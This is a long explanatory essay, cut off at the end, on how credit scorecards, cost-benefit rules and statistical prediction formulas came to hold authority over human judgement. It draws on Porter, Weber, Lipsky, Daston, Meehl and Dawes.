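# How Automated Decision Systems Acquired Authority over Human Judgement: Historical and Sociological Accounts

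## What is automated authority over human judgement?

Formulas, scoring tables and computer programs gain authority over human judgement when people act on their results without judging the case themselves. This began before computers. Officials, lenders, judges and doctors have all at times left decisions to a fixed procedure, even though it did not always produce better decisions and they did not always trust it. Historians and sociologists have tried to explain why.

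In US consumer credit, for example, anyone who wanted a department-store account or a bank loan before credit scores existed had to meet the credit manager. Josh Lauer, a media scholar who wrote a history of the industry, described the meeting to Ryssdal and Hollenhorst (2017) in *Why consumer credit is a matter of "social trust"*. The manager took the application, talked with the applicant and tried to gauge her integrity. She could explain that a late payment came from a medical debt or a lay-off, and the manager could allow for that. The manager could also take a dislike to her. In Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*, Lauer describes managers who tried to infer from what they knew of a person whether she was organised, mature and responsible, and who might reject an applicant they suspected of alcoholism.

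A clerk using a scorecard could take the manager's place. A *scorecard* is a table that gives points for each recorded characteristic of an applicant, which are added into one score. Early scorecards were sheets of cardboard, as *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) explains. The clerk asked each question, found the answer on the card, wrote down the points and added them up at the end. A specimen card from 1977, which appears in *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), gives 42 points for seven and a half years or more at one address and 30 for less than three and a half. It gives 16 points for a credit report with no bad marks and minus 13 for a report with one. The card has no row for medical debts or lay-offs.

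The applicant gets her loan if the total reaches the *cutoff*, a score set by management. The analysts who built the card first had to decide what counted as a "bad" account, and Poon found that lenders disagreed. Some counted one missed payment, others two in twelve months, and others three months with nothing paid. Managers and analysts therefore still exercised judgement, but they did so in advance, for all applicants at once, and without meeting any of them.

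### Terms

An *automated decision system* is a fixed procedure, on paper or in software, that turns recorded facts about a case into a decision, score or recommendation. The cardboard scorecard is an example. Its makers used a computer to work out the points, but the clerk needed only a pencil, and one industry veteran told Poon that lenders were still scoring by hand in 1990. Historians took some time to see how far back such procedures go. *The Digital Construction of Technology* (Ensmenger, 2012) describes how early histories of computing focused on the electronic computer, its inventors and its "firsts". Scholars turned only later to the business-machine firms of the late nineteenth century, which had processed data for decades before anyone built an electronic computer, and to the operators and programmers, many of them women, who did the work.

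Many of these systems rely on *actuarial prediction*, which means predicting a person's conduct from the recorded outcomes of people with similar characteristics. The clerk's total reflects how earlier borrowers with the same answers repaid and includes no finding about this applicant's honesty. *Mechanical objectivity*, in the historian Theodore Porter's sense, is the ideal of following rules that leave no room for personal judgement. Porter traces its appeal to officials whom outsiders distrust.

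An automated system's output has *authority* when people act on it without reconsidering the case themselves, whether from belief, duty, incentive or lack of an alternative. Authority is separate from accuracy, since people may defer to a bad formula or ignore a good one.

*Deference* means following a system's output instead of one's own judgement of the case. It is hard to observe because a clerk who approves an applicant the system recommends makes the same decision whether she judged the case herself or just followed the system. A high rate of agreement between people and a system is therefore weak evidence of deference. An *override*, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, is better evidence that someone formed their own view.

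Organisations often respond to worries about deference by putting a *human in the loop*, a person who must review or approve an automated output before it takes effect. That person may still approve everything. One possible cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, or to miss what the system fails to flag. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) uses "automation bias" only for accepting wrong advice, and "complacency" for failing to watch a system closely, including when it fails to flag something it should.

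### Four reasons for following an output

A person may follow a system's output because she believes it, as when a loan officer thinks that a table built from thousands of past accounts reflects more evidence than she has. She may follow it because her employer requires it, as when a clerk using a scorecard has no power to lend to an applicant who falls one point below the cutoff. She may be free to override it but be penalized for doing so, as when a caseworker has to write a justification only if she disagrees with the output. Or she may be unable to check it. Poon notes that lending software can show a sales agent only the final decision, without the score.

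All four people appear to behave in the same way, since each does what the system indicates, but they would respond differently to a wrong output. Proof of the error would change the loan officer's mind, while the clerk would still have to refuse. The caseworker would weigh the paperwork against the harm, and the sales agent would probably never hear of the mistake. A remedy that suits one of them may therefore be useless to another. Publishing error rates can weaken people's belief in the system, but it does not free anyone who has been ordered to follow it, and a right to override is little use to someone who cannot see what she would be overriding.

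In practice the reasons mix. Adensamer and colleagues note that people who work with decision support usually keep final responsibility for the decision, though in most cases they had no say in whether to adopt the system. Some work around it where they can. Others, who have little say, accept its results without question, and a manager who looked only at the results might think this second group trusts the system. Adensamer and colleagues also argue that responsibility can never exceed a person's scope for deciding. This is a claim about fairness and would be too hopeful as a description of workplaces, because they also argue that employers do hold staff responsible for outputs that staff can neither examine nor change.

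### Rules and discretion

Two older accounts of officials explain much of what automation changed. The first is by the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Economy and Society* was published after his death in 1920. He distinguished between obedience based on tradition, on a leader's personal gifts, and on law. Under legal authority, people obey impersonal rules, and they obey an official only so far as he acts within those rules. Such authority is typically organised as a bureau, with fixed areas of responsibility, a hierarchy, written files, and trained, salaried staff who apply general rules "without regard for persons". Weber thought the bureau was faster, more precise and above all more predictable than other forms of organisation, and that business wanted that predictability from the state.

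Weber also discussed a picture of the judge as an automaton, in which papers and a fee go in at the top and the verdict comes out at the bottom with its reasons. Jurists angrily rejected this picture, and he suspected they did so because a thoroughly bureaucratic justice would come close to it. On this account, a clerk using a scorecard faces roughly the same demands as a bureau's officials always had, but expressed in arithmetic.

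Weber's idea of authority is in one respect narrower than the definition above. He reserved the strict sense of the word for cases where people recognise a duty to obey, and treated separately the power of, for example, a large bank to dictate terms to borrowers who have nowhere else to go. The wider definition covers both kinds of power, since people may act on a figure they think is wrong.

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, concerns teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and others who deal with the public face to face. *Discretion* is the room a rule leaves an official or professional to decide a case on its particulars. Lipsky argued that these workers have a great deal of it, even if their formal position suggests otherwise. They have too many clients, too little time and conflicting goals, and supervisors cannot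 watch most of what they do. They therefore improvise by rationing their attention, sorting people into rough types and favouring those likely to succeed. Lipsky's main conclusion was that these routines together become the policy that citizens actually receive.

Discretion allowed a credit manager to hear about an applicant's medical debt, but also to refuse credit on a hunch. Lipsky nonetheless doubted that any organisation could eliminate it, because the work involves situations too complicated to reduce to a programme and requires responding to the individual.

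Adensamer and colleagues write that algorithms by necessity leave no leeway for judgement calls. That is true of the calculation, but people still choose the definitions, enter the facts and set the cutoff, and an employer can still permit overrides. In *Histories of artificial intelligence* (2023), Ali, Dick and colleagues claim more generally that automated systems tend to redistribute work, authority and responsibility rather than replace human labour. If they are right, the question in each case is who now exercises discretion.

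### How historians and sociologists know

Researchers rely mainly on archives, interviews, observation and the records of official inquiries, and each has its blind spots.

Archives preserve what people wrote before they knew how things would turn out, but they lack whatever nobody wrote down, and a private company need not open its files. Poon had this problem when she studied Fair, Isaac, the company that sold the scorecards. She found few traces of its first fifty years, her talks with its lawyers about some boxes of old papers came to nothing, and a receptionist made her leave the lobby. She worked instead from a retired executive's newsletters and from old trade literature in a Chicago library, where she found the lenders' side of the story. Public records also helped, though they took expertise to interpret. In congressional hearings in the 1970s, large retailers and finance companies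 defended credit scoring with remarkably uniform explanations and mentioned only an "independent consultant". A reader who did not know that a single firm then sold such systems could easily mistake one company's argument for the settled opinion of an industry.

Interviews can recover what the files leave out, but people remember selectively. The women who had coded data for the company could repeat twenty-year-old gossip word for word, yet could not recall the codes unless a former colleague prompted them. Poon completed 44 full-length interviews, largely through a network of former employees who were proud of the old firm, and she notes that the people who declined did not share this attachment. Her informants also had no good explanation for why lenders had resisted them for thirty years, and put it down to stubbornness. She calls this "Whig history", which presents the past as leading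 up to the winners.

Sociologists who observe people at work can see how practice differs from official procedure. Adensamer and colleagues cite Angèle Christin's study of criminal justice and web journalism, in which managers praised the effectiveness of new systems while employees avoided using them as much as they could. Interviewing only the managers would have produced a different finding. But observation covers only the present and usually only a few sites, and people may behave differently when they are being watched.

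Some official inquiries can compel documents and testimony, which scholars cannot do. The British inquiry into Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, and the Australian royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme of automated benefit debts, both made internal papers public. Inquiries are limited, though, because they start from a known disaster and their witnesses risk losing their reputations and sometimes their liberty. Ali and colleagues warn that an institution's defence of a system after a failure can differ from how people really used it.

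The record is skewed because public scandals leave far more documents than systems that operated without scandal. Credit bureau scores had been in use for almost fifteen years before their makers advertised them to the American public in 2003, and Poon remarks on how little anyone had noticed them. The famous cases can therefore show how an output gained authority and what followed when it was wrong, but not how often such systems go wrong. A thin record also does not prove that a system did well, since the people it harmed may never have found out.

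### Three questions

Three questions make cases as different as a loan counter and a courtroom comparable.

Somebody had to decide to buy an automated decision system, so the arrival of the technology does not by itself explain its adoption. Lauer, in a profile by the American Historical Association, calls that kind of explanation "the sin of technological determinism". Buyers were not always seeking better decisions. Ensmenger reports that historians often found other motives for computerisation: central administrative control, the advancement of a person or profession, or the wish to look modern. Often the buyers had already settled on their goals and saw the computer as a means to reach them.

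Disagreeing with an automated system can be hard both for officials and for the people whose cases they handle. An official who overrides the system may face extra work, a reprimand, or blame if the override turns out badly. Officials may also be short of time, since Adensamer and colleagues note that employers expect staff to decide faster once a system is in place, while also checking suggestions that they may only partly understand. The person whose case it is may have to pay a fee or a lawyer, or go months without money.

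The *burden of proof* is the duty to show that an output is right or wrong, and to bear the loss if one cannot. Lawyers allocate it openly, but elsewhere it tends to fall on whoever must act to change the result. The applicant at the loan counter knew which questions the clerk had asked her, but the scorecard's users were advised not to advertise the points, in case applicants changed their answers to score higher. Although this was sensible for the lender, it meant that an applicant could not check the clerk's addition. In larger organisations she may not know whom to ask, because managers, developers, auditors and caseworkers each handle part of the decision and nobody answers for the whole. Adensamer and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum".

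## Why did officials bind themselves to calculation before computers?

An official who decides by a fixed calculation gives up some of her power, since anyone who knows the rule can check whether she followed it. In *Trust in Numbers*, first published in 1995, the historian of science Theodore Porter (2020) asks why officials accepted this, and argues that strict quantification came from political and social pressure. He rejects the common assumption that governments and businesses copied quantitative methods from the natural sciences because the methods had worked so well there.

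Porter (1996) argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that experts bind themselves to rules where others distrust them and can put pressure on them. Specialists who know one another can settle most questions by informal judgement, but outsiders cannot follow that judgement and may suspect favouritism. If the outsiders are also powerful, the specialists have to show how they reached their answer, and a calculation by public rules is the easiest thing to show. Experts whose position is secure may use numbers but still decide for themselves. Porter defines an elite as the people who may use discretion in matters of public interest. He considers American accountants a relatively weak profession because they mostly may not use such discretion.

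The income tax code, for example, survives because the alternatives require more trust than anyone has, even though nobody believes that it works out what each person justly owes. A state could ask citizens to contribute their fair share, but they would plead hardship or point to the good they had already done. It could let experts set each person's bill, and Porter allows that the experts might do better than the rules. But their decisions would vary from place to place, and people would soon suspect them of abusing their power.

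Porter also points out that social and biological scientists adopted formal statistical tests before physicists did, which would be surprising if researchers had been imitating physics. The tests entered psychology through educational testing and through parapsychology, a field so distrusted that it needed any evidence of objectivity it could find. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because psychologists study variable populations, which suit statistical methods, and Porter accepts that they also had good scientific reasons for using the tests.

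### Actuaries and accountants

In Victorian Britain some life insurance companies took premiums for years and then failed before they could pay claims. A parliamentary committee asked actuaries, the specialists who calculate premiums and reserves, how the government could recognise a sound company. Experienced actuaries replied that no formula could do this. Porter's book quotes their warning that uniform rules might yield "uniform errors". One actuary, Charles Ansell, had told an earlier committee he feared that the post of government actuary would go to a gifted mathematician fresh from university with no experience of the business. Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review in Issues in Science and Technology, *In Numbers We Trust*, adds that the actuaries also warned of needless public alarm if companies disclosed too much. They proposed informal, private understandings with the regulator, and they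 largely got their way.

The actuaries had an obvious interest in keeping the state away from their books. But they did such calculations for a living, so discomfort with mathematics cannot explain their resistance.

American accountants made a similar case in the 1920s and 1930s and lost. Porter describes how leading accountants argued that figures alone are often misleading, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement. Federal regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants set up their own standards board so that the Securities and Exchange Commission would not dictate everything to them. The two professions used much the same argument, so its merits can hardly explain the different results. Porter's explanation is that American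 courts and regulators did not trust accountants to interpret. The comparison is loose, since it spans two countries and most of a century, but it fits his argument well.

### French state engineers

The engineers of the French Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, who planned the state's roads, bridges and canals, calculated a great deal. In 1844 one of them, Jules Dupuit, published a method for measuring a bridge's worth to the people who cross it by what they would be willing to pay. France had an economic theory of public works about ninety years before American law required a comparison of costs and benefits. Yet on Porter's account the French engineers used such figures to inform their own judgement. They were a small group with shared training and high standing, and they could settle most disagreements among themselves.

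*Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by the British campaign group The Corner House, makes the same contrast from the American side, reporting that politicians and other agencies could challenge engineers' judgement more easily in the United States than in France or Britain. Some French observers at the time connected numbers with the absence of a secure elite. As Porter reports, the social researcher Frédéric Le Play wrote in 1885 that a state with a hereditary aristocracy hardly needs statistics, because its rulers have been raised to govern. Le Play thought statistics were a poor substitute for the understanding such an upbringing gave, useful mainly because people without experience of public affairs could now rise to high office.

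Officials can have a method without being compelled to follow it, as the French case shows more clearly than any other in the book.

### The Army Corps of Engineers

The US Army Corps of Engineers built flood defences and kept rivers navigable. Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* reports that early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, and the Corps had little need to standardise its methods. In 1927 Congress ordered it to study all the major river basins. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) notes that the resulting reports used some quantification of costs and benefits to discipline a growing programme.

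The Flood Control Act of 1936 turned this practice into law. The Corps now had to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. The National Academies quote Porter's description of the act as an attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits". These were the habits of a patronage system, in which members of the committees that oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and seldom looked hard at its arithmetic.

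Porter describes how electricity companies and railways challenged the Army Corps of Engineers' calculations. The electricity companies, which regarded public dams as creeping socialism, sent representatives to the hearings to argue that the Corps had exaggerated the value of its electricity by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railways, which stood to lose freight to canals, made the Corps explain its sampling, traffic forecasts and choice of interest rate. These opponents rarely won, but they made it very hard for the Corps to fall back on its own discretion. Such challenges took technical knowledge and people to send to Washington, and a farmer in the path of a reservoir probably had neither.

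Rivalry between agencies caused more trouble. The Bureau of Reclamation built irrigation dams in the western states, and on the Kings River in California both it and the Corps wanted to build the same large dam. A presidential directive assigned the project to the Bureau if irrigation was the larger benefit and to the Corps if flood control was. Each agency calculated the benefits by its own method, and the results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. Afterwards the Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, pushed the agencies towards uniform methods, and the agencies brought in academic economists to apply them. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, stresses that engineers practised cost–benefit analysis before economists took it up.

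Porter, in an essay also titled *Trust in Numbers*, written 25 years after the book, says the engineers adopted cost-benefit accounting reluctantly. They had firm ideas about which rivers suited dams, and political negotiation had always been part of their planning. When critics challenged them, they claimed their choices were all a matter of calculation. Opponents could then hold them to that claim in hearings and lawsuits, and the engineers could not take it back.

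### Judgement inside the ratio

An invented example shows how much room the rule still left. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and will last 50 years. The engineers expect it to prevent $300,000 of flood damage a year and to save shippers $100,000 a year. Money that arrives decades from now is worth less than money today, so they discount the later benefits at a chosen rate of interest. If *B* is the yearly benefit, *r* the interest rate, *n* the number of years and *C* the cost, then

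ratio = *B* × [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)] ÷ (*r* × *C*)

At 3 per cent, the benefits are worth $10.29 million today. The ratio is 1.03 and the dam may go ahead.

| Assumptions | Yearly benefit | Interest rate | Benefits in today's money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' estimate | $400,000 | 3% | $10.29 million | 1.03 |
| Half the freight savings | $350,000 | 3% | $9.01 million | 0.90 |
| Higher interest rate | $400,000 | 4% | $8.59 million | 0.86 |
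| Higher rate, with $150,000 of irrigation added | $550,000 | 4% | $11.82 million | 1.18 |

If a railway persuaded the hearing to halve the estimated freight savings, or an economist persuaded it to raise the interest rate by one percentage point, the dam would be rejected. An engineer who then found some irrigation benefits could reverse that result. The arithmetic is correct in every row, but it does not determine which row the engineers should use.

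The main objection to taking the Corps's rule at face value is that it may not have bound anyone if the numbers remained negotiable. The Kings River dispute supports this objection, since each agency's method favoured its own mission. According to Ravetz's review, competing interests, including small and large farmers, also manipulated the two analyses. Better methods did not end the problem. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C., presents as typical a more recent dispute over flood control in the Chehalis Basin in Washington state, where benefit-cost analysis failed to settle the quarrel and even added to it.

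Porter concedes most of this. He writes that rule-following "is always a matter of degree", and that accountants hide many acts of judgement behind apparently routine sums. He would reply that the rule changed what officials had to defend. The Corps could once recommend a dam because its engineers thought it a good one, but under the rule it had to produce a traffic forecast and an interest rate, and a hostile expert could attack either. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the ratio decided which dams got built. To show that, one would need to know how many projects the ratio stopped even though Congress wanted them.

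People deferred most readily to the Corps's figures when its methods were loosest, because they trusted the Corps. The elaborate rules came after that deference had broken down, which complicates the idea that formal rules give numbers authority. The rules gave opponents a common language for disputing the results and put some of the burden of proof on the Corps, which had to show a benefit-cost ratio above one. Illinois prison officials would face similar distrust after a parole scandal in the 1920s.

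### Rules that assumed judgement

Porter explains why particular officials lost their discretion. *Rules* (2022), by the historian of science Lorraine Daston, traces a slower change in what people took a rule to be. Daston distinguishes "thick" rules, which come with examples and exceptions and which users are meant to adapt, from "thin" rules, which users should simply carry out. The sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict, a thick rule, sets the monks' portions of food and drink but lets the abbot allow more when the work is heavy. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend new work, loosely compares the contrast to the one between common law and legal codes. People who use thin rules tend to see discretion as something to remove or at least reduce. The reviewer also stresses that Daston does not claim a clean historical shift from thick rules to thin ones.

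Calculation was one area where thin rules took hold. Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* describes how the engineer Gaspard de Prony set out in 1791 to calculate about 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. He had read Adam Smith on the division of labour in pin-making and organised the work in the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the general formulas. Seven or eight people trained in analysis turned the formulas into simple steps. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic then did the additions and subtractions, about a thousand a day each, in duplicate to catch errors. Prony observed that the workers of the most limited intelligence made the fewest mistakes. The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could do the workers' job and designed one.

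Daston thinks historians have paid too much attention to the workers Babbage wanted to replace and too little to the small middle group who broke the problem into steps. That group still had to use judgement, as did the analysts who later decided what a lender's scorecard should count as a bad account. Prony later directed the school that trained the engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées. French engineers thus still used judgement to choose where to build a canal, even though they had removed it from adding up logarithms.

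The British civil service made a comparable division among its own staff. Jon Agar's *The Government Machine* (2003) traces how reformers and officials came to describe the service as a machine well before it had many machines. The Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, which set the pattern for the modern service, separated intellectual from mechanical work and recommended different recruits for each. In the twentieth century, officials who specialised in office methods pressed departments to mechanise the routine work. Agar sees the computer as in some respects a copy of this kind of bureaucracy, in which clerks carry out whatever general-purpose instructions they receive. He adds to Porter's account a case in which thin rules governed subordinates while senior officials, whom ministers trusted, kept their discretion.

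The office that prepared the Nautical Almanac, the Royal Navy's tables for navigation, is a small example of the change. Its superintendent in the early 1930s, L. Comrie, recalled that he used to ask one man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive the finished copy four or five months later. After the office brought in calculating machines, six or seven people did the same job from 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Daston reports that many of the new operators were low-paid unmarried women recruited by competitive examination. Planning and supervising their work took 20 to 30 per cent of the total effort.

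### Volume, speed and coordination

At the Nautical Almanac, Comrie had too many sums to do and too little money, and he said that the new methods cost at least 20 per cent less. Distrust played no obvious part. Two historians of American business treat such pressures as central. In *The Control Revolution* (1986), James Beniger argued that steam power let factories and railways move goods faster than managers could keep track of them, and that bureaucracy, standard forms and, in time, data-processing machines were ways to regain control. JoAnne Yates, in *Control through Communication* (1989), showed how American firms between 1850 and 1920 replaced word of mouth with written procedures, reports and filing systems as they grew too large for an owner to supervise in person.

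The customers for early calculating machines fit this explanation. Inventors had been building such machines since the seventeenth century, but they remained fragile and expensive. The first to sell in quantity was the Arithmometer, which the French businessman Thomas de Colmar invented in 1820. Daston gives its sales as only 500 between 1821 and 1865, whereas about 18,000 were in use by 1910. Insurance firms bought most of the early ones. By the second decade of the twentieth century, calculating machines were also common in census bureaus and railway offices. In 1929 Georges Bolle, head of accounting at a large French railway, described using punched-card machines to track freight and rolling stock. His motto was "First organize, then mechanize". The railway used the machines because it had more consignments than its clerks could follow by older means, not because anyone was accusing the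 clerks of favouritism.

Growing volume explains less about the Corps of Engineers, which made a fairly small number of very large decisions, and made them slowly. Faster arithmetic would not have settled the Kings River dispute, because both agencies had finished their calculations and disagreed about the method. Porter's argument about distrust, in turn, does little to explain why a railway counts its wagons. Growing volume led organisations to produce many more numbers, while distrust led officials to accept that a calculation could override their judgement.

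The explanations overlap. Porter acknowledges that the great expansion of water projects in the 1930s mattered as much as the new legal standard, because more money brought stronger opposition. Uniform methods also helped agencies to coordinate, as Beniger and Yates would expect. But the agencies had first tried to coordinate by negotiation, and they turned to common rules when that failed. Porter's account therefore better explains how officials lost discretion.

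### Is a calculation fair because it is impersonal?

Officials who adopted rules under pressure could also defend them on moral grounds. In Porter and Florin's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter says that rule-bound calculation "enforces a kind of equality", since nobody can get special treatment. He gives the example of a welfare system in which a few individuals hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. They might favour people close to them and, even without ill will, would probably serve people they saw as different especially badly. This is a serious argument for impersonal rules, and it also applies to credit managers who turn people away on a hunch. Porter would still let professional discretion temper the rules.

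The hope that arithmetic could settle disputes fairly is older than any of these officials. Ochigame (2020), in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, traces it to seventeenth-century England, where mathematicians drew up tables of "present value" to set fair terms for leases of church land. The tables used the same discounting principle as the dam example above. In 1706 the English government used such a calculation to set the sum it would pay Scottish interests, £398,085 and 10 shillings, in return for higher future taxes under a union of the two countries. Ochigame, drawing on the historian William Deringer, attributes the method's appeal partly to the Church's decline as an institution the public trusted, which is close to Porter's view.

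An impersonal rule can stop officials from playing favourites among people in the same class, but somebody still has to choose the classes. In 1881 the American life insurers Prudential and Metropolitan began to charge Black customers more than white ones. When civil rights activists objected, the companies cited differences in average mortality. The companies applied the rule impersonally, but it discriminated because they had chosen race as a category.

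Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts born in South Carolina before the Civil War, proposed a bill in 1884 to forbid the practice. His opponents produced statistics of deaths. Chappelle and his allies left the figures unchallenged and argued that past death rates were a poor guide to what Black Americans could achieve as they moved towards equality. The bill passed, and Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and New Jersey later passed similar laws. The episode fits Porter's account of how people use calculation once outsiders object, but it fits awkwardly with his account of why rules spread, because powerful companies had chosen this calculation for themselves.

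The industry defended itself more successfully in the 1970s, when civil rights and feminist activists again attacked the way it sorted customers. Ochigame cites the historian Caley Horan, who found that insurers promoted "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for her own risk, and advertised it to the public. They presented risk classification as an apolitical process based on objective calculation and too technical for activists to judge. Under actuarial fairness, any accurate prediction was fair, so critics could win only by showing that the insurers had predicted badly, which required actuarial expertise. By the early 1980s the insurers' campaign had effectively defeated the activists' attempt to pass a federal law requiring equal insurance terms for men and women.

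## Did formulas win authority by judging better?

The insurers who promoted actuarial fairness relied on the claim that their tables predicted well. Researchers have compared formulas' predictions with people's since the 1920s, and their results favour the formulas. Better prediction might be enough to explain the formulas' authority if officials and professionals adopted them for that reason, but there is much less evidence that these results persuaded anyone.

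### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how someone will turn out. Given a file of test scores, school marks and interview notes, a psychologist can weigh the facts in her head, which Meehl called the clinical method, or a clerk can put them into an equation or a table, which he called the statistical method. Meehl compared only how the facts were combined, and people may have gathered them in both cases.

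One study in Meehl's book, by Theodore Sarbin, followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term marks from two numbers, their rank at school and their score on an aptitude test. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. For women, the clerk's predictions correlated with the actual marks at 0.70 and the counsellors' at 0.69, where 1 is perfect. For men, the figures were 0.45 and 0.35. Meehl's book treats the two methods as equally good, but Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the gap for men significant. With only 73 men in the sample, the book's reading seems safer, but on either reading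 the counsellors gained nothing measurable from their extra information.

Meehl found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he chose them, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Pollock's collection of long extracts from the book, shows how carefully he qualified this result. The studies covered little besides reoffending, recovery from psychosis and success in training. Researchers often failed to describe the clinicians, and some had tested an equation on the same people they used to build it. Meehl thought it was too early to generalise broadly. Critics soon cast doubt on the one exception, which Grove and Meehl say he should have scored as a tie.

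### The count in 2000

Meehl's book alarmed clinicians and prompted many more comparisons. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. Grove and Meehl had already summarised the project, which covered 617 comparisons from 136 studies published in English since the 1920s. The clinicians ranged from people with no experience to medical specialists, and the outcomes they predicted ranged from diagnoses to bankruptcies. The researchers left out any study in which the formula used facts that the clinicians lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula used.

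Grove and Meehl counted a study for one side only if the gap in accuracy was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60 per cent of predictions correct against 50. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the clinicians. Neither experience nor professional training made a real difference. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they did not reveal a field where clinicians reliably do better.

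Grove and Meehl call these results "almost 100% consistent", which is true only if ties count for the formula. They count ties that way because a formula usually costs less to use, which is a reasonable argument for using formulas but doesn't show that they are more accurate. On accuracy alone, the studies support the more modest claim that formulas are often better than experts and seldom worse.

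### Why a crude sum can beat an expert

Statisticians normally choose the weights in a prediction formula by regression, which fits them to past cases as closely as possible. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a formula can beat experts even when its weights are not fitted this way. He and Bernard Corrigan had reanalysed five sets of data. They first standardised each measure, expressing it as a distance above or below the average so that test scores and school grades share a scale. They then tried equal weights and random weights, fixing only whether each measure raised or lowered the prediction. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

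| Task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling neurosis from psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' marks, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same marks, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

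Equal weights beat the average judge in every task. In the first, 29 clinical psychologists judged 861 patients from their personality test scores, and only five did better than an unweighted sum. The evidence is weaker for the professors' ratings, because Dawes could compare the admissions committee's judgement with the later rating for only 23 of the 111 students. Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums did worse than regression across their larger collection, as they did here for the psychiatric patients.

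A sum works because the errors in separate measures partly cancel out. If *M* measures each have a correlation of *v* with the outcome and *c* with one another, their sum has a correlation with the outcome of

*M* × *v* ÷ √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1) × *c*)

Three weak measures that each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another reach a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome when added together. The exact weights matter little. If two measures are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double have a correlation of 0.80. When there are few past cases, regression can do worse than equal weights on new cases because it fits the weights to accidents in the data. Dawes suggests a minimum of 15 or 20 cases per measure for regression.

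People lose accuracy partly because they are inconsistent. An admissions officer may give a test score great weight in the morning and little in the afternoon. Researchers have built formulas that imitate a particular judge by estimating the average weight she gives each measure. These formulas usually predict better than she does because they apply the weights consistently. But Dawes noticed that random weights did about as well as the estimated ones. The judges had contributed little beyond knowing which measures mattered and whether a high value was good or bad.

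He considered that contribution essential. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated how severe each case was overall. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had coded did.

One of Dawes's formulas predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they make love. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells the example and warns that researchers should ask about happiness first, because the counting may itself cause trouble; one woman decided to divorce after seeing her totals.

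### Where a formula fails

A formula cannot take into account a decisive fact that nobody built into it. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema nearly every week. A formula based on his habits predicts that he will go tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he won't. Such facts are too rare to appear in a table of past cases, but a person can recognise them at once.

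But people also see decisive facts where there are none. In another of Meehl's studies, 14 counsellors predicted the marks of 543 students. When they could see and adjust the formula's prediction, they tended to make it less accurate, though the result was only borderline significant. The counsellors who predicted worst did as well as the best once they could use the table. An employer who permits overrides therefore needs some way to tell a decisive fact from a hunch.

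Formulas also go wrong when they are applied to people unlike those they were fitted to. A university may fit its admissions formula to school-leavers and later start admitting people in their forties, whose school marks are decades old. Weighting every measure equally does not prevent this if a measure that once predicted success no longer does.

The most serious problem is the choice of which outcome to predict. Dawes's formula for graduate students predicted what their professors would think of them. If the professors underrated some students unfairly, a more accurate formula would reproduce the unfairness more faithfully. Dawes accepted that outcomes such as marks and diagnoses were "short-term and unprofound", but replied that nobody had shown that experts predicted anything deeper any better. This is a good defence of formulas against experts, but it gives no reason to think that either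 is predicting the right thing.

Critics also objected that a correlation ignores the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes answered that schools and employers mostly need to rank candidates, and a correlation is a good measure of how well they are ranked. His answer works for filling a fixed number of places, but less well for a hospital deciding whether a patient is psychotic, where one kind of error may do much more harm than the other.

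### Accurate formulas that people ignored

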